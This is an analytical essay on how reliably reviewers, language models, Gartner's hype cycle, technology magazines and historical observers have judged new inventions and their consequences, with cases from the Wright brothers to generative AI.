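Newer work on ICLR gives both better and worse results for reviewers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between reviewers' scores and citations over about 17 months, far above the NeurIPS figures. They also cite an earlier analysis of ICLR by Tran and colleagues.

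| | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 (Cortes and Lawrence) | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 (Tran and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2025 (Huang and Zhou) | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The correlation in the bottom row probably overstates how well reviewers predicted citations. Huang and Zhou took equal numbers of papers at most levels of score, which gave them many more papers with very high or very low scores than a random sample would contain. This widens the range of scores and so raises the correlation, whereas selection by a conference narrows the range and lowers it. They also had usable citation data for only 126 papers, and left out papers that nobody had cited.

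Huang tested whether reviewers can recognise papers that change the direction of research. The study gave a paper a high score if the work that later built on it differed from the work it had built on. Among 8,586 accepted papers, this score had almost no correlation with reviewers' scores (−0.003). Including only accepted papers again lowers the correlation, and the measure also has faults. It ranked a prize-winning paper on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, in the bottom third. Rejected papers that reappeared elsewhere scored as high on this measure as accepted ones on average, but the comparison leaves out the 71% of rejected papers that never reappeared.

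Authors may judge their own papers better than reviewers do, if they have to rank them against each other. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked researchers with several submissions to the 2023 ICML conference to rank their own papers before the reviews arrived. The papers they ranked first averaged 20 citations over the next 16 months, twice as many as those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, authors' top choices averaged 27 citations and their bottom choices 14. When the same authors' papers were sorted by reviewers' final scores instead, the highest-scored averaged 26 and the lowest-scored 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

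Of the 22 papers in the study that collected more than 150 citations, the conference had rejected seven. Seventeen of the 22 were the first choice of at least one of their authors. This is less impressive than it looks, because an author with only two papers has to rank one of them first, and several co-authors might rank the same paper. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers gave it a final score of 5 out of 10, lower than they gave its authors' other submissions.

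Authors are much less reliable when they rate a single paper on its own. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors in 2021, and the typical author gave a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. This suggests that asking a company which of its releases matters most may be more informative than asking whether the latest one is a breakthrough.

### Language models as reviewers

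How well language models predict citations depends heavily on the model and the question. Huang had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate how disruptive each ICLR paper might be from its title and abstract. The ratings did worse than chance at picking out the 2% of papers that other ICLR papers cited most. Huang and Zhou used the same model to score papers one at a time and in groups of five. The correlation with citations was 0.24 for papers scored singly and 0.38 for those scored in groups, compared with 0.57 for human reviewers' scores. The group scores still predicted citations after the researchers controlled for the human scores, so they may contain information that the human scores lack.

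A larger model did better in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), where gpt-oss-120b matched or slightly exceeded human reviewers at identifying papers that reached the top 1% by citations. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to predict citations and gives examples of rejected papers that the model rated higher than reviewers did. One is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text, which reviewers rated 5.25 and the model rated 7.70. Other papers have since cited MMBench 1,618 times. *ReviewGuard* presents these examples as illustrations and does not claim that the original reviews were mistaken.

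A language model tested on old papers may have learned from text written after those papers became famous, which would give it hindsight that human reviewers didn't have. A fair test would have a model score new papers now and check the citations years later. None of these studies did that, and the models they tested are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

### What reviewers judge and what citations count

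Defenders of peer review can reply that predicting citations isn't the reviewers' job. Huang suggests that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit, which have little to do with long-term influence. Lawrence compares NeurIPS papers to the intricate and sometimes impractical knives Sheffield apprentices made to qualify for their trade. He thinks the conference judges technical skill well but impact badly.

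The instructions to reviewers in 2014 only partly support this defence. Significance was one of the four criteria, and reviewers had to consider whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them. The top score was for "a seminal paper for the ages". Reviewers also gave a separate impact score, with 2 for work that might have a major impact on part of the field and 1 for incremental work. Among accepted papers, the impact score had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, compared with 0.05 for the main score. But the two committees agreed much less about impact (a correlation of 0.27) than about quality (0.54). Asking directly about impact seems to help a little, although experts find the question harder. People who call an AI release a breakthrough cannot use this defence, because they are predicting impact.

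Citations are a flawed standard too. *Citation analysis of computer systems papers* found that average counts ranged from about four at one conference to 152 at another, so comparisons make sense only within a field. A few papers also collect most of the citations. In the ICML sample, the average paper had about 15, and half had four or fewer. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of the count to stop such papers from dominating the result, but the resulting correlation is little evidence of whether reviewers can spot the rare paper that matters most.

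Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of influence. Researchers cite a benchmark like MMBench whenever they test a model on it, whether or not it changed their thinking. Engineers can also use a method in a product for years without writing a paper that cites it. Wainer and colleagues knew of no research linking computer science papers to changes in what programmers do, so they considered only scientific importance. Citations reflect use even less well for commercial AI systems, because hundreds of millions of people may use a model whose developer never published a paper on it.

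## Hype-cycle research and lists of breakthrough technologies

Many companies consult Gartner, a research and consulting firm, when deciding what technology to buy. They rarely consult citation counts, which are a poor measure of how much a commercial technology matters. Gartner has published a chart of emerging technologies since 1995. Its analysts judge whole technologies about once a year, rather than a single AI system on the day of its release. But their judgments are published with dates, so other people can check them. Their readers also have money at stake. According to WHYY's *Believe the hype*, the full report cost $7,500, and most buyers were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds.

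### How Gartner's curve works

Gartner's hype cycle charts a technology's visibility over time. In the firm's own guide, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) describe a curve that rises quickly to a peak, collapses, and then climbs slowly to a plateau.

| Stage | Attention | Products | Adoption by the target market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A demonstration or announcement gets wide publicity | Laboratory prototypes | None |
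| Peak of Inflated Expectations | The media speculate about effects on business and society | Expensive early versions that need a lot of adapting | Almost none |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early trials fail in public and the press loses interest | Some suppliers merge or close while others improve their products | Under 5% |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Users learn what the technology is good for | Second and third generations | From under 5% to about 30% |
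| Plateau of Productivity | People accept that the benefits are real | Versions that work out of the box | About 30% and growing fast |

Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mainly to speculation in the media, and the second to better products and wider use. In effect, they add two curves together:

*V*(*t*) = *h*(*t*) + *m*(*t*).

Here *V* is the technology's visibility at time *t*, *h* is a burst of speculation that fades, and *m* is the attention that comes from real performance and use, which grows slowly at first. A trough appears when *h* fades before *m* has grown much. Text messaging skipped the trough because people took it up before there was much hype. A technology whose *m* never grows stays in the trough. Near the peak, *V* consists almost entirely of *h*, so a high peak is poor evidence that *m* will become large.

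Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Early on they judge mostly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption. The position can depend on the application. In 2003 Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition might be on the Slope in call centres but in the Trough on desktop computers. They expected a normal technology to take five to eight years to pass through the cycle, a "fast-track" one two to four years, and a "long-fuse" one a decade or two.

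Some of the hype cycle's claims can be tested. Linden and Fenn write that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, which would be false if most rose steadily or never aroused any enthusiasm. They also advise companies not to ignore a technology just because it has disappointed people, which makes sense only if a fair number of such technologies recover. A forecast that a technology will reach the Plateau within five years is easy to check five years later.

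The curve as a whole is much harder to refute, because the guide allows so many exceptions that it is hard to think of a technology's history that would not fit one of them. A technology that disappears may have become "embedded" in other products or gone "extinct". A "phoenix" goes through the cycle several times, and artificial intelligence was one of the examples. A "ghost" works but attracts too few users, and may re-emerge later. Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a ghost four years before Netflix began streaming to subscribers.

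### Two decades of charts

In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote a retrospective of Gartner's hype-cycle charts after finding no useful one. It appeared on LinkedIn and then in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The article begins with the first chart, from 1995, which included object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that is now so common that nobody remarks on it, and emergent computing, which has dropped out of public view. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

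Mullany counted more than 200 technologies across 20 years of Gartner's charts, and over 50 of them appeared only once. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

A technology that appears on the chart once and then vanishes is not necessarily a false alarm. Gartner (2016) describes the chart as a selection from more than 2,000 technologies, chosen for their promise of competitive advantage over the next five to ten years. Analysts may drop an entry because another seems more urgent, or because they have renamed it or merged it with something else. But the 50 or so technologies that appeared only once, about a quarter of those charted, aren't evidence for the curve either, since nobody published their path along it.

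The omissions are harder to excuse and count as misses, because Gartner chose from a very long list and was trying to find the technologies that would matter most. Mullany found that some major technologies never appeared on the charts and that others appeared late. *Worth Reading* (2020), a networking blog's short summary of Mullany's article, makes the stronger claim that nobody noticed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Linden and Fenn had warned in 2003 that the fastest technologies were hard to detect in advance.

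Mullany judged outcomes himself, without setting criteria beforehand, and an investor in start-ups may define success differently from a company choosing software. In a broader estimate in August 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies follow the whole hype cycle and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover.

If both figures describe the same set of technologies, half of all technologies go through a boom and then enter the trough (0.2 / 0.4). On these numbers, only 20% complete Gartner's full sequence by recovering, while 30% stay in the trough and the other half never enter it.

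A technology in the trough would then have a 40% chance of recovery. The other half of technologies never enter a trough. If the ones among them that come into wide use make up a share *s* of all technologies, the overall success rate is 20% + *s*, so a technology in the trough has a worse than average chance only if *s* is more than 20%. We can't work out *s* from *The Economist*'s two percentages.

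In *The hype cycle model* (2016), the management researchers Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed the research on Gartner's hype cycle and searched the firm's technology databases for evidence that hype cycles exist. They found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They thought the idea of hype, with its peaks, disappointments and recoveries, was worth keeping, but not necessarily the hype-cycle model. The way Gartner places technologies on the curve may explain some of these problems. Analysts who expect a trough also decide when a technology has entered one, and they can easily find a few public failures for almost any new product.

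### Why promoters exaggerate

In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine found that hype followed very different patterns in internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. They concluded that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect each other. For example, someone let down by one internet-telephone service in 2001 could still believe that phone calls would move to the internet, and that wider belief would keep money coming in. A field without such a belief is more vulnerable when a prominent project fails.

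This work belongs to the sociology of expectations, which treats promises as part of how a technology gets made, not just as forecasts that turn out true or false. Researchers and founders need money, staff and allies before they have results. Funders have to choose between promises, so a team that gives modest odds can lose to one that promises more. Once funders accept a promise, the team must be seen to make progress towards it, and competitors feel they have to pursue it too.

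Five years after its September 1999 issue, which had a cover story about a computer that would assemble itself in a beaker, MIT Technology Review published an essay arguing that innovators must make promises to keep investment flowing. The essay's best example is Moore's Law, the prediction by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies set their pace to match the prediction, which helped make it true.

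If this account is right, people will make inflated promises both for technologies that later succeed and for ones that later fail, because both need money at the start. The promises are therefore weak evidence of whether a technology will succeed. They may even be most extravagant for projects that need the most outside money for the longest time.

Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, lists many groups that profit from exaggeration, including venture capitalists, consultants, university press offices and entrepreneurship programmes. One of his examples is a 2001 forecast by the US National Science Foundation that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. The field received more than $20 billion of government support, partly because of that forecast. In 2019 Funk put the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanotechnologies, at far less than $5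 billion. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not quite comparable because the forecast covered nanotechnology as a whole.

Funk's own doubts have a mixed record. He doubted that hyperloop, a scheme to send passenger pods through near-airless tubes, could justify its cost, and the best-known company building one closed in 2023. He named WeWork among the start-ups with record losses, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. But he thought people were overrating electric cars, whose market share he called modest. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. He placed AI in a "speculative bubble" and cited the losses of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that has since developed some of the leading AI models. If most hyped technologies fail, a sceptic who doubts all of them will usually be right but will miss the ones that succeed.

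### Forty picks from MIT Technology Review

*MIT Technology Review* makes simpler predictions than Gartner. Since 2001 it has published lists of ten breakthrough technologies, without placing them on a curve. The four lists published between 2001 and 2005 named 40 technologies, including data mining, brain-machine interfaces, quantum cryptography and viruses that infect mobile phones.

Funk checked all 40 listed technologies and found that four had markets above $10 billion, so by that standard the lists' precision was 10%. That is probably much higher than the base rate, since the editors could have chosen from thousands of research projects and very few ever lead to a market of that size. The lists also missed smartphones and cloud computing, and their recall is unknown.

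David Rotman, an editor at the magazine, judged the early picks much more favourably, finding many still relevant, though often in a changed form. Fábio Duarte of MIT reached a mixed verdict in the same magazine in January 2026, after teaching a course on the lists with James Scott. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* summarises his view that, over 25 years of picks, some changed the world and others failed. He was more interested in why the others failed and how to turn them round.

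Funk and Rotman disagree largely because they measure success differently. Funk's test, a market of $10 billion, is clear and easy for anyone to apply, but it undercounts several kinds of success. Natural language processing, which gets computers to handle ordinary speech and writing, was on the 2001 list. Much of its value reaches people inside search engines, phones and free chatbots, so the size of its market depends on what an analyst includes. The 2004 list included treatments based on RNA interference, which switches off particular genes. US regulators approved the first such drug in 2018. Patients with rare diseases can benefit greatly from a drug that earns too little to pass Funk's test.

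Market size can also overstate a technology's importance. Companies may spend heavily on a product that mostly replaces another, and sales figures do not subtract the value of the product it replaced.

The "still relevant" test has the opposite fault, since almost any broad field will pass. In the *Technology Review* essay on the 1999 cover stories, Rotman writes that it would be "truly astonishing" if the biggest technology challenges of 1999 were no longer challenges. But a problem stays relevant until it is solved. Risi and Sharma's lenient recount of the diplomatic cables had a similar weakness, since it gave credit for the right subject even when the cable was minor. Rotman also works for the magazine whose picks he was judging.

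Whether the hype about gallium arsenide was right depends on what exactly people predicted. For years its promoters said this fast but expensive material would replace silicon in computer chips. It didn't, because buyers had come to expect chips to get cheaper, but it did become a key material in the high-speed chips of mobile phones. The forecast about computers was therefore wrong, though someone who had predicted only that gallium arsenide would be important could claim to have been right. To score a list of breakthroughs fairly, we would need its editors to write down, in the year of publication, what each technology was supposed to do and by when.

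### Generative AI on the curve, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI has moved along Gartner's curve almost exactly as the theory predicts. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype* reports that it went straight to the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2023. That August, Gartner also placed it at the peak on a separate chart for sales technology. Smithers (2023), in *the AI bubble, again*, shared the news with an academic mailing list and commented that marketing insights contain about as much truth as horoscopes.

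*Gartner's 2024 AI Hype Cycle* reports that generative AI had started down from the peak on the 2024 chart. BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the Trough of Disillusionment by August 2025. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst attributed the speed of movement on the AI chart partly to the amount of investment.

Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI covered 30 technologies. Hwang, a reporter at the Korean outlet Digital Today, writes that coding assistants and tools for summarising text or generating video were climbing the Slope of Enlightenment, and that none of the 30 had reached the Plateau. In July, Gartner called large language models the most mature of these technologies in *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), and expected assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the Plateau soon.

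These positions depend heavily on what the analysts treat as one technology. THE Journal's *Gartner* (2024) reported in August 2024 that AI had "hit rock bottom" on the hype cycle. The entry covered cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, and Gartner thought their problems might be growing pains. Generative AI as a whole was still near the top of the curve that summer.

The definition of the Plateau also seems to have changed. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put its start at about 30% adoption. On the 2026 chart, a technology must have stabilised over two or three generations and delivered proven practical benefits. Hwang reports that more than half of the target market has adopted generative AI, which would put it well onto the Plateau under the 2003 definition.

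By that stricter test, Gartner has some reason to hold back. Moore (2026) writes that in a Gartner report from October, just 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals. In another survey from 2026, Gartner found that 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or organised themselves around it. Gartner (2026) also found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, though more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

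Use and capability grew throughout the supposed slump. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 700 million in August 2025. In July 2025, weeks before the news that generative AI had reached the Trough, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months later, in a year when Gartner placed no generative technology on the Plateau.

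None of this directly contradicts Gartner, because its charts measure expectations and business results. Gartner observed in October 2026 that concern about generative AI had moved from what the models could do to whether applications were reliable and paid for themselves. But the technology was far from stalled, even though the word "trough" might suggest that it was.

Gartner also makes forecasts that are easier to score than a position on a curve, because they include a number and a date. Gartner (2024) predicted in July that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works. Even if this proved right, it would be weak evidence that generative AI had disappointed. Companies run trials so that they can drop the ideas that fail, and a rate of 30% is hard to interpret without the rate for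 other new software. Gartner now expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, and that forecast has the same problem.

### What a peak or a trough tells an observer

Nobody can be sure of a peak while it is happening. An observer in 2023 could see that attention to generative AI was higher than ever, but not whether it would keep rising. Whether 2023 was a peak also depends on the measure. Expectations among business buyers may have peaked that year, but ChatGPT had seven times as many weekly users two years later.

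A technology that gets intense attention is more likely to matter than one of the thousands of projects that nobody outside a laboratory has heard of. Attention is much less useful for choosing among technologies that all receive it, because their promoters have the same reasons to exaggerate. A lack of attention is also only weak evidence that a technology will not matter. Text messaging spread with little publicity, and Mullany found several important technologies that the hype-cycle charts had overlooked. Similarly, historians later selected many cables that diplomats had marked as routine.

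A trough in the hype cycle is evidence that results fell short of what buyers were promised. Buyers may have expected too much, expected it too soon, or been unable to fit the technology into their work. BigDATAwire reports a Gartner finding that only 43% of organisations thought their data was ready for AI, which reflects the state of the buyers more than that of the models. Falling use or a halt in measured performance would be a better reason than gloomy coverage for a forecaster to lower an estimate of AI's eventual consequence.

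Linden and Fenn write that during the quiet period, trials continue, suppliers fix the faults that early users complained about, and a few adopters begin to benefit. In the notation above, these are signs that *m* is growing while *h* fades. An observer can track them by counting how many buyers renew their contracts and repeating the same performance tests each year, without deciding where the technology belongs on Gartner's curve.

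## How earlier inventions were received when they appeared

Most of the inventions whose full effects are now known appeared before Gartner began charting technologies in 1995. For those, the best evidence is what people wrote at the time. The cases below range from an Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 to a supposed superconductor of 2023. They were chosen to include inventions that people recognised at once, ones they doubted or overlooked, and ones they celebrated too soon, so they can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is.

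### The Wright brothers, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on December 17, 1903. Scientific American reported the flight as a success in June 1904, although in the popular story experts refused to believe it for years and the magazine mocked the brothers. The magazine later doubted a much larger claim the brothers made in a letter to a French army officer, that they had made flights of up to 39 kilometres near Dayton, Ohio, in the autumn of 1905.

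Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (January 13, 1906) said more information was needed before anyone relied on reports of the Wright brothers' flights. It noted that Samuel Langley, a much better-known experimenter, had never successfully launched a machine with a man aboard. The editors also could not see how American reporters had missed such flights near a fairly large town.

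Twelve weeks later the magazine's editors changed their minds. The Wrights had by then named 17 witnesses. The editors sent all of them a list of questions, and eleven replied. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported that the brothers had "already solved the problem of the century".

*Wrong about the Wright brothers* (2020), a blog post, argues that the doubt was brief, and justified because the claim was enormous and came without proof. That is mostly fair, though Scientific American's editors had passed up an earlier chance to check. Kelly (1940), in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, recounts that A. I. Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, watched the first circular flight in September 1904. Root sent Scientific American an eyewitness account, but its editor did not investigate.

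The magazine misjudged the capability jump but did not doubt the consequence, since its January article called the alleged experiments "tremendously important". Dayton's newspapers made the same mistake, although the evidence was only eight miles away. They had sent reporters to a trial in 1904, when the engine misfired and the machine covered about sixty feet. Later, passengers who had seen longer flights from passing trams came to one newspaper's office to ask why it had printed nothing. Its former city editor told Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

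The Wright brothers flew over an open field but would not let experts study their machine, so neighbours knew more about the advance than most aviation specialists did. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright gives reasons for "keeping secret the construction of our power flyer", although Kelly, the brothers' authorised biographer, thought journalists had invented the secrecy as an excuse.

Public flights in France settled the matter in 1908. According to Van Hare's (2016) retrospective on the Scientific American article, French pilots kept their wings level in turns for fear of crashing, and they saw the Wright machine bank steeply and circle the field. On September 21 it stayed up for an hour and a half, three times as long as the French record set about two weeks earlier.

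People who accepted that the Wrights could fly were not necessarily better at judging what would follow. Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, was among the first scientists to believe them, but in 1907 he argued that a speed of 34 miles an hour was so dangerous that aeroplanes would always be impractical. The Wrights thought their machine might be useful for military scouting. Orville later told Kelly that they might have sold all their worldwide rights for $10,000 just after the first flights.

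### X-rays and penicillin

Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays was accepted quickly. On January 1, 1896, Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, posted copies of his first paper on the rays to colleagues, with photographs that included the bones of his wife's hand. Four days later a Vienna newspaper put the discovery on its front page and suggested that surgeons could use the rays to examine fractures and find bullets. Doctors were doing so within weeks. Many physics laboratories already owned the equipment, so others could check the claim. Observers were right that X-rays were a breakthrough and that their main use would be in medicine, but they did not foresee the burns and cancers the rays would cause.

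Penicillin was not an obvious breakthrough when it first appeared. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance that killed many bacteria. He suggested using it to treat infections, but the title of his paper highlighted its use in isolating one kind of bacterium in the laboratory. The substance was unstable, and chemists who tried to purify it gave up. Penicillin attracted little interest until 1940, when a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey showed that a purified extract cured infected mice. By 1944 factories were producing it for the Allied armies.

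Readers of Alexander Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillin did not foresee how important penicillin would become, but nobody had a usable drug to judge yet. The most useful conclusion they could have drawn was that someone should keep trying to purify it.

### The transistor, 1948

Bell Telephone Laboratories announced the transistor, a tiny amplifier made from a crystal, on June 30, 1948. PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) describes a long, technical press conference at which reporters heard a radio that used transistors. The speakers said the transistor could probably replace the vacuum tube, the bulky glass device that then amplified signals in electronic equipment, but they said little else about its uses. The next day the *New York Times* gave the announcement fewer than 40 lines on page 46, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Cold Reaction by Newspapers toward Big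 Invention*. The museum also cites a survey of the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that found no article on the transistor in 1948 or 1949.

The *Times* described the device correctly but, judging by where the editors put the story, misjudged its importance. Later writers have made the notice sound worse than it was. The notice's opening sentence, which the IT History Society quotes, mentions "several applications in radio", but the economist Nathan Rosenberg writes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that the notice suggested only better hearing aids.

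Specialists did much better. *New Amplifier* (1948), published in *Physics Today* in August, judged the transistor suitable for "a variety of practical applications". *The Transistor* (1948), published in the trade magazine *Electronics* in September, went further. It predicted "far-reaching effects on the technology of electronics" and expected the device to replace vacuum tubes in a wide range of uses.

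The *Electronics* article also gave reasons that readers could check. A transistor needed no heated filament and drew about a tenth of a watt, so engineers could pack many of them into a small space without them overheating, with large computers given as the extreme example. Early transistors would cost slightly more than comparable tubes but should eventually cost less, because manufacturers would not have to pump the air out of them. The article also stated clearly that the device produced only 25 thousandths of a watt, failed at high radio frequencies and was noisier than a tube.

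The coverage in *Electronics* did not mention the possibility of making many transistors on one piece of crystal. That invention, the integrated circuit, came about ten years later and accounts for much of the transistor's effect on the world. The magazine therefore recognised that the transistor was important but did not foresee how important it would be. One correct judgment is also little evidence of how often the magazine was right when it called an invention important.

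### Nuclear fission, 1939

In September 1933 the journal *Nature* reported a warning by Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, that people who looked for power in the transmutation of atoms were talking "the merest moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms with an accelerator, and he was right about those experiments, which used far more energy than they released. Although he is remembered for dismissing nuclear energy, he could not have been judging fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, because it was unknown until the end of 1938.

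Rutherford did have wider doubts. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, says he doubted that anyone could harness the atom to do the world's work. But Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* credits him with understanding the atom's energy better than anyone, and with fearing that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round the obstacle soon after Rutherford's speech. If a neutron could split a nucleus and free more neutrons, each of those could split another nucleus, and the process would sustain itself. He patented the idea and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he knew of no element that would behave this way. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium had been split, he thought at once that it might be such an element.

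By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi, then the leading expert on neutrons, first responded to the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, and put the chance at about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard told this story years later, so hindsight bias may have exaggerated it.

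Physicists quickly agreed about the jump, because they could reproduce fission within days of hearing about it. They disagreed about what would follow, though Fermi and Szilard may have differed less in their estimates of the odds than in their views of how to respond. Szilard recalled that both thought of themselves as conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi's own estimate of ten per cent supported Szilard's response, since a precaution against a risk of that size is worth taking if its burden is less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent.

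Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris showed that fission does release neutrons. Fermi led the team that produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942. His estimate of ten per cent may still have been reasonable, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen.

### Celebrated too soon

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. The claim raised hopes of nearly unlimited energy, and Utah's legislature soon voted $5 million for research. Most of the other laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed. By early May most physicists had rejected the claim, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for it.

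The LK-99 episode followed the same pattern, but faster. In July 2023, a group of Korean researchers posted papers online claiming that the material LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Videos of floating samples spread on social media, and some commentators predicted a new age of electronics. By mid-August, laboratories in several countries had traced the effects to impurities and ordinary magnetism. Enthusiasts in both episodes were wrong that a breakthrough had occurred, but they may well have been right that a real one would have had enormous consequences.

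Automatically disbelieving claims of breakthroughs in superconductors would have meant rejecting a real one. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recalls that physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1987, researchers found a compound that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and anyone with the ingredients could check the result.

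A real jump can also lead to little. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it. Thousands of people came to watch the first attempt to launch it in 1857. Brunel intended it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic. By Grace's account, its cargo holds were never full, and its owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

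The reception of the first transatlantic telegraph cable is harder to judge. New Yorkers celebrated it with a parade on Broadway in 1858. Messages to London had previously taken more than a week by ship, and the cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. At that rate, a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and no other worked until the *Great Eastern* laid one in 1866. People who predicted that Atlantic telegraphy would transform communication were right, even though the 1858 cable did not do so.

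### Judging the jump and judging the consequence

Observers can check a capability jump sooner than its consequences, so their judgments of jumps should be more reliable. The cases only partly support this, since Scientific American, the Dayton newspapers and the believers in cold fusion and LK-99 all misjudged capability jumps. The clearer difference is that mistakes about jumps didn't last as long as mistakes about consequences.

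| Mistaken verdict | What it was wrong about | How long until evidence overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor | Jump | About four weeks |
| Cold fusion works | Jump | About six weeks, for most physicists |
| The Wrights' long flights are doubtful (Scientific American) | Jump | Twelve weeks |
| The transistor merits a few lines on page 46 | Consequence | A few years |
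| The *Great Eastern* will pay its way | Consequence | About five years |
| Aeroplanes will always be impractical (Bell) | Consequence | About ten years |

The transistor's entry is approximate. Time's *The Versatile Midgets* called it the most exciting new development in electronics three and a half years after its invention, but most of its effects came later.

Mistakes about whether an invention was a real advance differed in large part because outsiders could test some inventions more easily than others. Laboratories around the world could make X-rays or LK-99, so they settled those claims within weeks. For the Wrights' flights, Scientific American had to rely on witnesses, and most French aviators were not convinced until they saw the machine fly in 1908. An AI model that anyone can use is therefore easier to judge than one that a company describes but does not release.

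### Why uses are hard to foresee

Rosenberg tried to explain why people misjudge an invention's consequences even after it plainly works. One reason he gave is that inventions arrive in a primitive state. The first electronic digital computer, ENIAC, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was bound to be unreliable. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, doubted there was a large market for computers, and for machines like ENIAC he may have been right. But he failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and faster computers would become. Rosenberg cites surveys in which companies spent about 80% of their research and development money on improving existing products.

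Experts can misjudge how much a technology will improve even over a short period. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine for aircraft because it believed the turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Rosenberg writes that within a year British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

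An invention may also need another one before it becomes useful. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because, they said, light had never been important in communications. Lasers were of little use for telephone calls until engineers developed glass fibres that could carry the light. The best Atlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000. To foresee this in 1960, the lawyers would have had to predict progress in glass as well as in lasers.

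People also tend to see a new technology as an improvement to an old one. Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". Early railways were meant to feed canals, in places where the land was unsuitable for digging one. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages where wires could not go, such as between ships, and did not think of broadcasting. Fleming's paper was similarly narrow. An inventor usually sets out to solve a specific problem, and the important use may lie in another industry. Steam engines, for example, were first used to pump water out of flooded mines.

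Good performance is not enough either, because buyers have to want the product at its price. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew very well but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars.

Useful forecasts about new technologies often existed, but everyone else had difficulty knowing whom to believe. Rosenberg concludes that people deciding on a new technology often lack even a "marginally informative" idea of the odds, but his own examples suggest that this is too strong. David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, imagined broadcasts of news and music to every household while Marconi was thinking about ships. The magazine *Electronics* had well-informed coverage of the transistor within three months of its announcement.

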